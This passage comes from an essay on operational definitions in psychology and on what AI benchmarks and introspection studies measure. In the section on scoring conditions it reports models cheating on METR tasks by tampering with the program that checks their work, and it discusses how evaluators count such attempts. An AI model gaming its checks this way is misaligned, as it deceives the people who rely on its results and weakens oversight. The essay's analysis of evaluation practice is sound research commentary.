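where N is the amount eaten by time t, and K and n are constants. The value of n stayed between 0.67 and 0.71 even when he changed the rat or the size of the food. With n at 0.7, a rat eats about 1.6 times as much in two hours as in one. Skinner could establish this without asking what hunger is or whether a rat feels it, which is the best kind of argument for his approach.

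But the Harvard psychologists disagreed with one another. Verhaegh's *Psychological operationisms at Harvard* reconstructs their debate from letters and notebooks. In his 1935 manifesto, Stevens promised a revolution that would make further revolutions impossible and declared that psychology's only business was to measure what organisms can discriminate. Boring's comments on the drafts show that he had supplied both phrases. Skinner told Stevens in a letter that Stevens had inherited this focus on discrimination from Wundt and Fechner, and that someone who set out to study behaviour would take a long time to reach the subject. Boring later classed behaviourism as a kind of operationism, and Skinner responded by reversing the classification.

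Verhaegh concludes that they mostly used operational definitions to justify what they were already doing and to attack rival schools. Skinner eventually decided the project had been a mistake. He wrote in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28* that psychology had not needed to redefine subjective concepts.

They could disagree in this way because Bridgman's principle does not specify which operations to use. It allows even introspection. A psychologist at Cornell could define clearness as what a trained observer reports under certain instructions, and other laboratories could repeat the procedure. Someone who objected that such reports are unreliable would need a reason to prefer other operations, and most experiments on people also involve spoken instructions and answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bridgman counted mental and "paper-and-pencil"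 operations as well as physical ones, and never gave a convincing reason for preferring the physical ones.

### Can two tests disagree?

Psychology students still learn to define their variables operationally. Green (1992) describes the usual lesson in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*. If researchers cannot measure anger directly, they measure something like loudness of voice or blood pressure instead and treat that as the operational definition of anger.

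Suppose a man answers an insult quietly while his blood pressure rises sharply. A researcher who judges anger by voice finds that he is not angry, and one who judges it by blood pressure finds that he is. If "anger" means nothing more than the procedure used to measure it, both are right. Their disagreement has ended, but only because they are no longer talking about the same thing. They also cannot ask which measure is better, since each is accurate by its own definition. The philosopher Donald Gillies made this objection to the strict version of the doctrine, arguing that if the method defines the concept, there is no point in asking whether the method is valid.

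Carl Hempel, another philosopher, objected that concepts would multiply endlessly and scientists would lose the simple general laws they were looking for. Bridgman was less sure that nature is simple, and he thought people should show that two procedures measure the same thing before assuming it. That is reasonable advice, but he also wanted every detail of a procedure specified in case it mattered. For example, he asked how someone measuring a moving streetcar should jump aboard with the ruler, and whether the ruler's material would make a difference. Experiments can show whether a wooden ruler and a steel one give different results, but they can't show that one of the results is a mistake unless "length" means more than what a particular ruler gives.

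The philosopher Uljana Feest thinks this criticism misses what psychologists were doing. In *Operationism in psychology*, Feest (2005) argued that they were "partially and temporarily specifying their usage of certain concepts" by saying what they would take as evidence. Tolman defined a rat's hunger by the time since its last meal because he needed a way to control hunger in his experiments. He did not deny that hunger is also a feeling. Boring's article on intelligence fits this account well, since he said he expected to extend the definition.

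Feest's main example is memory, as she explained to Sutton (2025) in *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*. Suppose people read a list of words that includes "garden". In a recall test, they try to remember the words. In a priming test, they might complete the fragment "gar" with the first word that comes to mind, and the researcher checks whether having read "garden" makes them more likely to give it. Under some conditions, people do badly on recall tests and well on priming tests. A researcher who used only recall would then report that they had forgotten the list, while one who used only priming would report that they remembered it.

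Psychologists concluded that there was another kind of memory, which they called implicit memory. At first they identified it by priming tests, which let them study it before they had a clear concept of it. What they learned could then lead to other ways of measuring it. On a strict operational view, the difference between the two test results would be no more surprising than the difference between a person's height and weight. Psychologists learned something from it because they had expected both tests to show what people remembered.

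Feest's account describes good research more fairly than the textbook slogan does. In the 1950s some psychologists also began to recommend measuring a concept in several ways. According to Green, in *Operationism again*, the psychologist R. C. Grace thought earlier researchers were wrong to believe that one operation was enough to define a new concept. But if a definition is temporary, psychologists need a way to decide when to change it. They also need to know whether measures that partly agree are measuring the same thing.

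### How to test a test

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a way of answering these questions, which they called construct validation. They explain that not every test has to measure a construct. An employer can use any test whose scores predict which applicants will work well, even if the test involves moving blocks around and nobody knows why it works. A spelling test can be a fair sample of the words pupils should know. A construct matters when someone claims that a test measures a quality that no single outcome or set of tasks adequately defines.

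In their invented example, students' scores on test X have a correlation of 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) We can use the scores to predict sweating without deciding what X measures, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety is an interpretation. X might measure academic ambition instead, since ambitious students would also be upset by failing. If so, a threat to the students' money should give a different result.

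The next step is to work out what else should be true if X measures proneness to anxiety, and then to check whether it is. Cronbach and Meehl imagine these results.

| Compared with test X | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings of the student's tenseness by members of the same fraternity | 0.45 |
| Loss of mental efficiency after painful electric shocks | 0.55 |
| Score on the Taylor Anxiety Scale, an existing questionnaire | 0.68 |
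| Social class, career aims and values | negligible |

Patients with an anxiety disorder also have the highest average score, followed by depressed patients, people without a diagnosis, and people with a psychopathic personality. The negligible correlations are evidence against X measuring ambition, which should be related to a student's career aims. The other results fit what psychologists believe about anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl argue that together these results would justify substantial confidence that X measures proneness to anxiety.

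None of these comparisons has to be a perfect standard. If a psychologist checks a test of rigidity against a psychiatrist's opinion, the opinion may be no better than the test. The psychiatrist may have rated an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient had straightened a desk blotter. In other cases a perfect match would be a bad sign. A questionnaire about attitudes to the church should give churchgoers higher scores on average, but if it separated them completely from everyone else, it would probably be measuring attendance.

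A test can become more trustworthy than the judgments that first supported it, as thermometers did. Psychologists originally valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl wrote that if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would by then believe the test and look for something that had affected the child's schoolwork or the teachers' judgment. Psychologists may often be right to do this, but a teacher's opinion and a test score may also disagree because the teacher is judging something different from what the test measures.

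### What correlations leave open

Cronbach and Meehl admitted that a failed prediction is hard to interpret. If two tests of one construct do not correlate as expected, the fault may lie with either test or with the idea of the construct. Two tests of shyness might give different results because one has badly written questions, or because one measures reluctance to speak in public and the other measures discomfort with strangers, which are different things.

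Successful predictions have a similar weakness. In the anxiety example, X might measure how unhappy people are in general. Unhappy students may seem tense to their friends, do worse after a shock, and score high on an anxiety questionnaire. Depressed patients came second in the comparison of groups, which fits this explanation fairly well. The correlations rule out academic ambition because somebody thought of that explanation and looked for evidence against it. To rule out general unhappiness, researchers would need to test people who are unhappy but not anxious and find that they score low.

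More such correlations would not help much, because another explanation may predict all of them. This is one reason Borsboom asks whether the attribute causes the scores. If calming people lowered their scores on X, but cheering them up without calming them did not, that would be better evidence than another questionnaire that correlates with X.

The Implicit Association Test shows how long such a question can stay open. People sort words and pictures as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. Pleasant words might share a key with pictures of one group of people, and later with pictures of another. The score depends on how much faster people are with one pairing. In 1998 Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz proposed that the test measures differences in "implicit social cognition", roughly the attitudes and associations people may not report when asked.

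For this claim to be true, the test has to measure something that ordinary questionnaires do not. A correlation between its scores and people's stated attitudes would not show this, because the two would also correlate if the test were a less direct way of measuring the same attitudes. *The Implicit Association Test*, a review in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, found that few studies could distinguish these possibilities, and that those that could gave little or no evidence of a separate implicit attribute. It also found that the test's validity as a measure of attitudes varied by topic and was low for self-esteem. Researchers have a clear operational definition, since they know exactly how to calculate the score, but they still disagree about what the score means.

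### Different scales under one name

Psychologists call it the jingle fallacy when someone assumes that two tests measure the same thing because they share a name. An example is treating the PANAS and a pleasantness rating as interchangeable because both are called measures of positive affect. The opposite mistake, the jangle fallacy, is to assume that two tests measure different things because their names differ. A scale of "perseverance" might include the statement "I finish what I start", and a scale of "self-discipline" might include "I see tasks through to the end". Finding that perseverance predicts self-discipline would then reveal very little, because the two statements mean nearly the same thing.

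Depression scales show how far tests with the same name can differ. In 2017 the psychologist Eiko Fried compared seven common scales and found 52 different symptoms among them. One can measure the overlap between two scales by dividing the number of symptoms they share by the number that appear on at least one of them. The result is 1 if the scales list the same symptoms and 0 if they share none. Here are two short invented scales.

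| Symptom | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | yes | yes |
| Tiredness | yes | yes |
| Poor sleep | yes | no |
| Loss of appetite | yes | no |
| Guilt | no | yes |
| Loss of interest | no | yes |
| Hopelessness | no | yes |

The scales share two of seven symptoms, an overlap of about 0.29. The figure depends on a counting rule, much as the number of colours did. If "loss of interest" and "hopelessness" counted as one symptom, the overlap would rise to 2/6, or about 0.33.

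Suppose that patients rate each symptom from 0 to 3. A patient who rates every symptom 2 scores 8 on scale A and 10 on scale B. She then takes a drug that completely restores her sleep and appetite but changes nothing else. Her score falls to 4 on scale A and stays at 10 on scale B. A trial using scale A would show that the drug had halved her depression, while one using scale B would show no effect. Each trial would have correctly measured the symptoms on its scale. But someone who knew only that both had used "a depression scale" would think that one had failed to replicate the other.

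Low overlap between scales need not produce such different results. If people who sleep badly also tend to feel guilty and hopeless, scales with different questions can still rank patients in much the same order. The results are most likely to differ when a treatment, or a difference between groups, affects some symptoms and not others.

Psychologists add to the problem by building new scales instead of using existing ones. Elson and colleagues counted scales in 2023 and pointed out that many are new and that researchers rarely reuse them. A new scale can be justified, for example when the old one is badly worded. But a scale that only one team has used is difficult to check, because no other team has compared it with existing scales, as Regnault compared thermometers.

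A computer can at least help find the duplicates. In 2025 Dirk Wulff and Rui Mata used language models to compare the wording of psychological scales. Such a model can turn each sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar lists for sentences that have similar meanings. "I finish what I start" and "I see tasks through to the end" should get similar lists although they share only one word. Researchers can compare whole scales this way to look for scales that have different names but nearly the same questions, or the same name but very different questions.

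This is quicker than giving every scale to the same people, but it shows only how similar the questions are in meaning. Two scales may ask almost the same thing and still get different answers, perhaps because one is about the past week and the other about a person's whole life. Answers to questions that look unrelated, such as those about sleep and guilt, may have the same cause. Researchers can use embeddings to help choose which scales to compare, but they then have to collect answers from people to find out whether the scores agree.

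### Agreeing on a definition

If everyone used the same definition, voice-anger and pressure-anger would not both be called anger. Depression is a good test of how far a shared definition helps, because psychiatrists have an official one. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists nine symptoms of major depression and requires at least five of them, including low mood or loss of interest, over the same two weeks. Psychiatrists who follow the manual can therefore mean the same thing by the diagnosis, and researchers in different places can select similar patients.

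But patients can meet the definition in 227 different ways, because it requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. Two patients with five symptoms each may share only one. The rule settles who receives the diagnosis without showing that these patients have the same disorder. Nor has it led researchers to use the same questions, since Fried's seven scales cover 52 symptoms.

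Consensus has helped less with emotion, as Kleinginna and Kleinginna's permissive definition shows. A committee can usually make a definition more acceptable by making it vaguer, or more exact by leaving out things some members care about. Even an exact definition that everyone accepts may cover only part of a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that everyone could define length by a standard metre, and the definition still wouldn't cover everything people mean by length.

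Agreeing on a scale is easier than agreeing on a concept, and it is enough for some purposes. If all trials of new drugs included scale A, doctors could compare the drugs' effects on sleep, appetite, sadness and tiredness. But scale A would not detect the benefit of a drug that relieved only guilt. It would be safer for each trial to report the symptoms separately and add a second scale with different questions.

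## What do AI evaluations measure when a capability has no agreed definition?

AI researchers also attach one name to tests that measure different things. They compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers usually present the score as a measure of some ability, such as reasoning or understanding what other people believe. GSM8K, for example, contains school arithmetic word problems. A model gets a point for each answer that exactly matches the correct one, and researchers treat the total as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning. It is easy to check that a model solved 90 per cent of the problems but harder to say whether it reasons well, partly because people mean different things by "reasoning".

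### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined how often benchmark authors define what they are measuring. It started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model screened those for relevance, and people chose the final 445. Twenty-nine experts then answered a list of questions about the papers, such as what ability the benchmark was meant to measure, where the tasks came from and how the scoring worked.

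The reviewers found a definition in 78.2 per cent of the papers. They judged 52.2 per cent of these definitions to be widely agreed and 47.8 per cent to be contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Of all the benchmarks, therefore, about 41 per cent had a widely agreed definition, 37 per cent had a contested one, and 22 per cent had none.

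The paper reports these figures inconsistently. Its results apply the 47.8 per cent only to benchmarks with a definition, but its recommendations apply it to all the benchmarks. An appendix gives a different count, with 203 widely agreed, 225 contested and 27 undefined, although it also lists 99 papers that gave no explicit definition. Reviewers may have counted a concept such as translation as widely agreed even when a paper never defined it. On the appendix's count, about 45 per cent of the benchmarks measured something with a widely agreed definition. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, summarise the review as finding that more than half of the benchmarks had contested definitions or none, which is true on either count.

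The reviewers often disagreed with one another, which is a bigger problem. Two of them independently assessed each of 46 papers to check their consistency. Bean and colleagues report a moderate average agreement of 0.524 over thirty questions, on a scale where 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect. The reviewers almost always agreed on whether scoring required access to a model's inner workings (0.90). On whether a paper explicitly defined what it was measuring, they gave the same yes-or-no answer only 54 per cent of the time, which scores 0.07. Two people who each said "yes" at random to 78 per cent of the papers would have agreed more often, about 66 per cent of the time.

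The sample was small, and the 78.2 per cent is evidently a rough figure. The reviewers may have had different ideas of what counts as an explicit definition. If a paper says it tests "reasoning, including arithmetic and logic", one reader may see a definition and another only a list of examples. Better instructions could probably have fixed this, since the reviewers were judging only what was written in the papers.

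The reviewers also checked whether each paper gave any argument or evidence that its benchmark measures what the authors claim, and 53.4 per cent did. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of the others could not easily tell whether a two-point lead was due to chance.

A benchmark can fail to measure what its name suggests for ordinary reasons. For example, people take AIME, a mathematics exam, without a calculator, so the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on it and still fail at the same kinds of problems with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend choosing questions that represent the whole range of tasks, and testing separately for other skills that affect the score, such as following a strict answer format.

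The review leaves out newer benchmarks and those that companies released without submitting them to these conferences. Bean and colleagues do not dismiss a benchmark just because people disagree about the larger concept. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics problems, but ask for more clarity when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

### From "reasoning" to a score

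In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers should borrow a method from social scientists, who have long had to measure disputed concepts such as democracy. Their framework has four levels, which might apply to reasoning as follows.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Broad concept | Everything people mean by "reasoning" |
| Stated definition | Solving a problem by steps that each follow from the information given or from earlier steps |
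| Instrument | 100 logic problems, an instruction to show the working, and a scoring rule |
| Score | 65 out of 100 |

The broad concept of a capability includes incompatible ideas of what counts as having it. An engineer may care only whether the answers are right, while a teacher may also want to see how a pupil reached them. Researchers have to choose among these ideas and say what they would observe if a model had the capability. They then build a test, score models with it, and check whether the scores make sense.

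Suppose that model A gives 80 correct answers, 50 of them by valid steps, and model B gives 70, 65 of them by valid steps. A is better if reasoning means getting the right answer, but B is better by the definition in the table. The two rankings do not conflict, because they use different definitions of reasoning. But if the scoring program marks "0.5" wrong because the answer key has "1/2", the scores are wrong under both definitions. The framework separates problems with the definition from problems with the instrument.

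Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go straight from the first level to the third. For example, MATH and FrontierMath are both benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, but MATH describes its subject as problem-solving, and FrontierMath describes its subject as the contribution AI might make to mathematical research. As with the depression scales, a model could do well on one and badly on the other without contradiction.

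Skipping the definition can also leave it to the people who write the questions. Two stereotype benchmarks used questions written by online workers but had no rule on whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Each worker had to decide, much as Titchener's observers did with the word "exciting". Where workers decided differently, the benchmark combined two concepts in one score.

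Sometimes the missing definition is a rule for what to count. Researchers want to know how often a model repeats its training text word for word, which matters for privacy and copyright. They have to decide how long a repeated passage must be to count, and Wallach and colleagues mention 30 or 50 tokens (words or parts of words) as possible minimums. A model that often repeats passages of 40 tokens, but never longer ones, would have a high rate of copying under the 30-token minimum and a rate of zero under the 50-token one.

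A written definition also lets people who do not build AI systems object to it. Someone with a disability, for example, might point out that a test for demeaning language omits calling disabled people "inspirational". The omission is easier to notice in a list of definitions than in a scoring program. However, the framework cannot make people agree, and two laboratories could follow it carefully and publish scores for two different kinds of "reasoning". Wallach and colleagues argue for their approach with worked examples and do not test whether it produces better benchmarks.

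### Looking for abilities behind the scores

Another approach is to start with the scores and look for a pattern. If several benchmarks measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others, and scores on these benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on unrelated ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied this idea to the results of 4,395 models on 19 tests from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, which included detecting sarcasm, recognising shapes from computer code, and keeping track of objects as people swap them.

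The basic method assumes that each score is a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, plus an error. With two abilities, f₁ and f₂, a model's score on one test is

x = L₁f₁ + L₂f₂ + e

where L₁ and L₂ say how much the test depends on each ability, and e covers everything peculiar to the test, such as confusing instructions. Suppose a model has 2 units of the first ability and 1 of the second. A test with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give it 1.9 before the error, and a test with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would give it 1.2. Researchers see only the scores. A computer looks for weights and abilities that reproduce the way scores on different tests rise and fall together.

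A researcher, not the computer, names each ability, which psychologists call a factor, by looking at which tests have large weights on it. Kearns describes an earlier study in which Ilić and Gignac found that one factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores. They called it "Artificial General Ability", after the general factor in human intelligence tests. Burnell and colleagues had used only 29 models and found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension.

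Kearns suspected that the dominant factor in such studies mostly reflected the models' size, meaning their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so a factor that affects every test could simply reflect size. Applying the standard method to the 19 tests produced a factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tests had in common. Size explained about 47 per cent of the variation in that factor.

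Kearns then took account of each model's size and let scores rise along an S-shaped curve, because multiple-choice scores start at the level of guessing and cannot exceed 100 per cent. The dominant general factor disappeared, and the three largest factors now accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns associates the first with counting and simple rules, the second with sarcasm and common sense, and the third with reasoning in several steps, and concludes that the general factor was a stand-in for model size.

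The results do not quite support that conclusion. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size gave almost the same division, 41, 37 and 14 per cent. So the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. All three new factors also still increase with size. Even a factor that closely follows size could be a real ability, just as a child's vocabulary grows with age but is not the same thing as age.

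The data are also limited because all the questions were multiple choice and came from one collection. Many publicly available models are also slight variations on one another, so 4,395 of them provide less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would. Ilić and Gignac had cut their own sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates.

This kind of analysis can show that a shared name is misleading. If scores on two tests of "reasoning" were no more closely correlated than scores on a reasoning test and a geography quiz, people should stop treating them as interchangeable. It could also show that a total score hides large differences. Models that did well on one of the 19 tests, which involved remembering facts from a table about penguins, nearly always did well on another about coloured objects (a rank correlation of 0.93). But the ability to tell whether a sentence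 about sport is plausible was only weakly correlated with the ability to work out who is lying in a chain of accusations (0.11).

The analysis cannot settle whether the third factor should be called "reasoning". Someone who thinks reasoning requires understanding can accept every number and still say the factor is only a skill at following steps. Kearns also does not claim that the factors cause the scores, and suggests testing this by altering the parts of a model thought to produce an ability. If the alteration lowered scores on every test with a large weight on one factor and left other scores unchanged, there would be better reason to treat that factor as a single ability.

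### When the scoring conditions change

The software around a model can greatly change its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses, the programs that pass information to a model and carry out its actions.

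ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. With the Standard harness, the model selects what to write in its notes and keeps them throughout the game. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its earlier private reasoning, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
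|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

People usually quote the best result for each harness, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, according to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Without those settings, the model lost its reasoning after each move and eventually lost its earliest moves too.

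ARC Prize wants to compare companies' models through the same simple interface, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products. If the aim is to compare models with people, OpenAI has a good point, because human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago. But if every company supplies its own memory software, a higher score may come from better software rather than a better model.

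Both scores are useful as long as readers don't confuse them. TNW reports that many articles, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent, achieved with the provider adapter, with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent, also with the provider adapter.

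The human standard also depends on a rule. ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public ones. Both can be right, because a game counts as solvable if some people solve it. For each level, ARC Prize compares the model's number of actions with the median among players who finished, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. Astra, with the adapter and maximum effort, used fewer actions than that median on 96 per cent of levels.

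Evaluators also have to decide how to score cheating. The research organisation METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It completes four without cheating, passes three by tampering with the program that checks its work, and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so its horizon is probably under 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is longer. Leaving those attempts out gives four successes in seven, or 57 per cent.

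An employer who needs the work done should count cheating as failure. A researcher who wants to know what the model could do without cheating might leave out the attempts where it cheated. But this assumes the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, when it may have cheated on exactly the ones it couldn't do.

### Has AGI arrived?

After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "has arrived". Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* notes that OpenAI had not made this claim and that there is no agreed test for AGI. The article defines AGI as a system that can match or beat people at essentially any cognitive task, while ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

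The same system could fare differently under these definitions. For example, a system might already do every office job as well as a person but need a million examples to learn a new card game that people pick up in ten minutes. It would come close to meeting the first definition and clearly fail the second. Entrepreneur also quotes a third definition, on which AGI is the point where people can trust a system's output without checking it, a standard few human colleagues would meet.

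ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, even though the benchmark has AGI in its name and Astra's score was nearly perfect. It had said before Astra's release that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, so this limit is sensible, but it means that people can use the benchmark only to find something a system still can't do, not to confirm that AGI has arrived.

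Forecasts of AGI also depend on how the term is defined. The forecasting site Metaculus has one question about a "weakly general" system, which would have to pass several tests on a computer, and another about a general system, which would also have to assemble a model car using a robot. A forecaster can expect the first system years before the second without contradiction. Two forecasters who give different dates for "AGI" may therefore agree about how fast AI is progressing but mean different things by the term. Asking both when an AI system will be able to assemble the model car would show whether they still disagree.

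### Prediction without a shared concept

Someone choosing an AI model may not care what "reasoning" means. A hospital could choose a model the way the employer Cronbach and Meehl describe chose applicants, by using any benchmark that predicts how well the model will help patients. Wallach and colleagues discuss a looser version of this argument, that current evaluations may be flawed but "kind of work". They respond that this is no longer enough because people now use AI in so many real settings. Wider use is a reason to demand better evidence, but it doesn't show that existing benchmarks predict badly.

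A model's scores on some benchmarks help predict its scores on others. Kearns left out each of 19 tests in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the 80 per cent of models that scored lowest on the missing test to work out how those abilities related to its scores, and predicted the scores of the top 20 per cent. The average squared error was 3.56 for predictions from model size alone, 1.47 for an existing method that uses the other tests' scores, and 1.16 for Kearns's method.

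The case for Kearns's method over the existing one is much weaker. Kearns's method did better on 12 of the 19 tests, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70 per cent of the gap between the two averages comes from a single test, in which the model works out when a person was free to do something.

Being able to predict a model's score on one multiple-choice test from its scores on 18 others also doesn't mean we can predict whether the model will be useful. Bean and colleagues found that only 23 of the papers they reviewed compared benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting. They judged another 119 benchmarks to be realistic in themselves. For most of the rest, readers couldn't tell from the paper whether a higher score meant better performance anywhere else.

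In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they should do, such as call an ambulance or see a doctor. When the researchers gave the descriptions straight to the language models, the models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home. The models' scores on standard medical questions did not predict how poorly people would do when using them.

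Some participants left out important symptoms, and some did not follow a correct suggestion from the model. The models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. But the result is strong evidence that a model can score well on written cases without doing as well in conversations with patients.

The hospital would therefore do better to test models with patients. It could use the results without defining medical reasoning, but it would still have to define a good outcome. On their own, the models in the study chose the right course of action only about 56 per cent of the time, far less often than they named a relevant condition. A hospital that counted only correct diagnoses would have overlooked this weakness, even though the course of action is what matters most to someone wondering whether to call an ambulance.

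A benchmark that predicts well today may also stop doing so. The questions sometimes appear in models' training data, and Bean and colleagues note that scores dropped significantly when researchers replaced GSM8K's questions with new ones of the same kind. Companies also have commercial reasons to raise their scores. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

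Knowing what a benchmark tests helps in judging whether its scores will still be useful when conditions change. Suppose a hospital knows only that last year's models gave its doctors better advice if they scored higher on a benchmark. It has little basis for guessing whether the same will be true of this year's models, or of patients using them at home. If it also knows that the benchmark tests diagnosis from a complete list of symptoms, it can expect the scores to be less reliable when patients describe their own symptoms and leave some out.

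## Do words such as "introspection" and "emotion" keep their meaning when applied to AI models?

Some researchers want to know what goes on inside AI models, partly because a model that could report accurately on its own workings would be easier to check. They describe what they find with words that people first used about themselves, such as "introspection", "emotion" and "scheming". For Titchener, introspection meant observing one's own experience. The definitions AI researchers use leave experience out, so a model could meet them without having any. These researchers also disagree about what else introspection requires.

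### Guessing the temperature

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan call a model's report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state of the model that helped cause the report. They asked Gemini, Google's model, to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. Comșa and Shanahan concluded that Gemini was imitating how human writers talk about their work, so the report was not introspective.

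Their other example uses the temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model picks an unlikely next word. The model gives each possible next word a probability and then picks one at random using those probabilities. If two words have probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent at a temperature of 1, the less likely word's chance falls to about 6 per cent at 0.5 and rises to 33 per cent at 2.

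When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it didn't have one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and use the sentence to estimate whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". They accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence led to the answer. They did not measure how often such answers are right.

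Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone could read the sentence and make the same guess. They compare the guess to the announcement of a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone used on them while they slept, and says they have a fever. The report is accurate and the fever helped to cause it, but few people would call it introspection. Their own definition requires a model to learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same computation or less.

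Song and colleagues tested four newer models at temperatures from 0 to 2, asking for a factual sentence, a crazy one, or just a sentence. The models nearly always judged the temperature to be high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever it actually was. A model that answers this way is right half the time if half the sentences come from high temperatures. Overall, the models did no better than chance, and they judged their own sentences no better than other models did. The tested models' answers don't meet even the lighter definition, which also requires accuracy. But the prompts broke the link between temperature and style, and a model free to choose its own style may do better.

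Under Song and colleagues' definition, a model's own reports could stop being introspective without any change in the model, if someone invented a way to read its internal states that took little computation. This makes sense for deciding whether a model's reports are worth having, which is what Song and colleagues care about, but it is strange as a description of what the model does.

### Predicting its own answers

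In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of their answer to a question. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model did this better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But models could not predict some properties of longer answers, and had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway them.

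A model may also predict itself best because no other model resembles it so closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with pairs of sentences, only one of them grammatical. For each of 21 models, they compared the probabilities it gave the two sentences with its answer when asked which was better. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. The result shows that a fair test has to compare a model with others very like it. It does not refute Binder's result, because these models had no special training in self-prediction.

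### Injecting a thought

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, sets stricter conditions for introspection. A model's report of its own state must be accurate and must depend on that state. The influence must run inside the model, not through text the model has already written. The model must also register the state before putting it into words. A model could fail this last condition if researchers pushed it towards saying "love" and asked what it was thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and then say "love" only because of the push.

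While a model processes text, its activity at each stage is a long list of numbers. Lindsey recorded these numbers just before Claude, Anthropic's model, answered a request such as "Tell me about dust", and subtracted the average for other words to get a list that represented dust. He then told Claude that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, added the dust numbers to its activity, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. He counted an answer as a success only if Claude reported an injection before mentioning the word and then named the word correctly.

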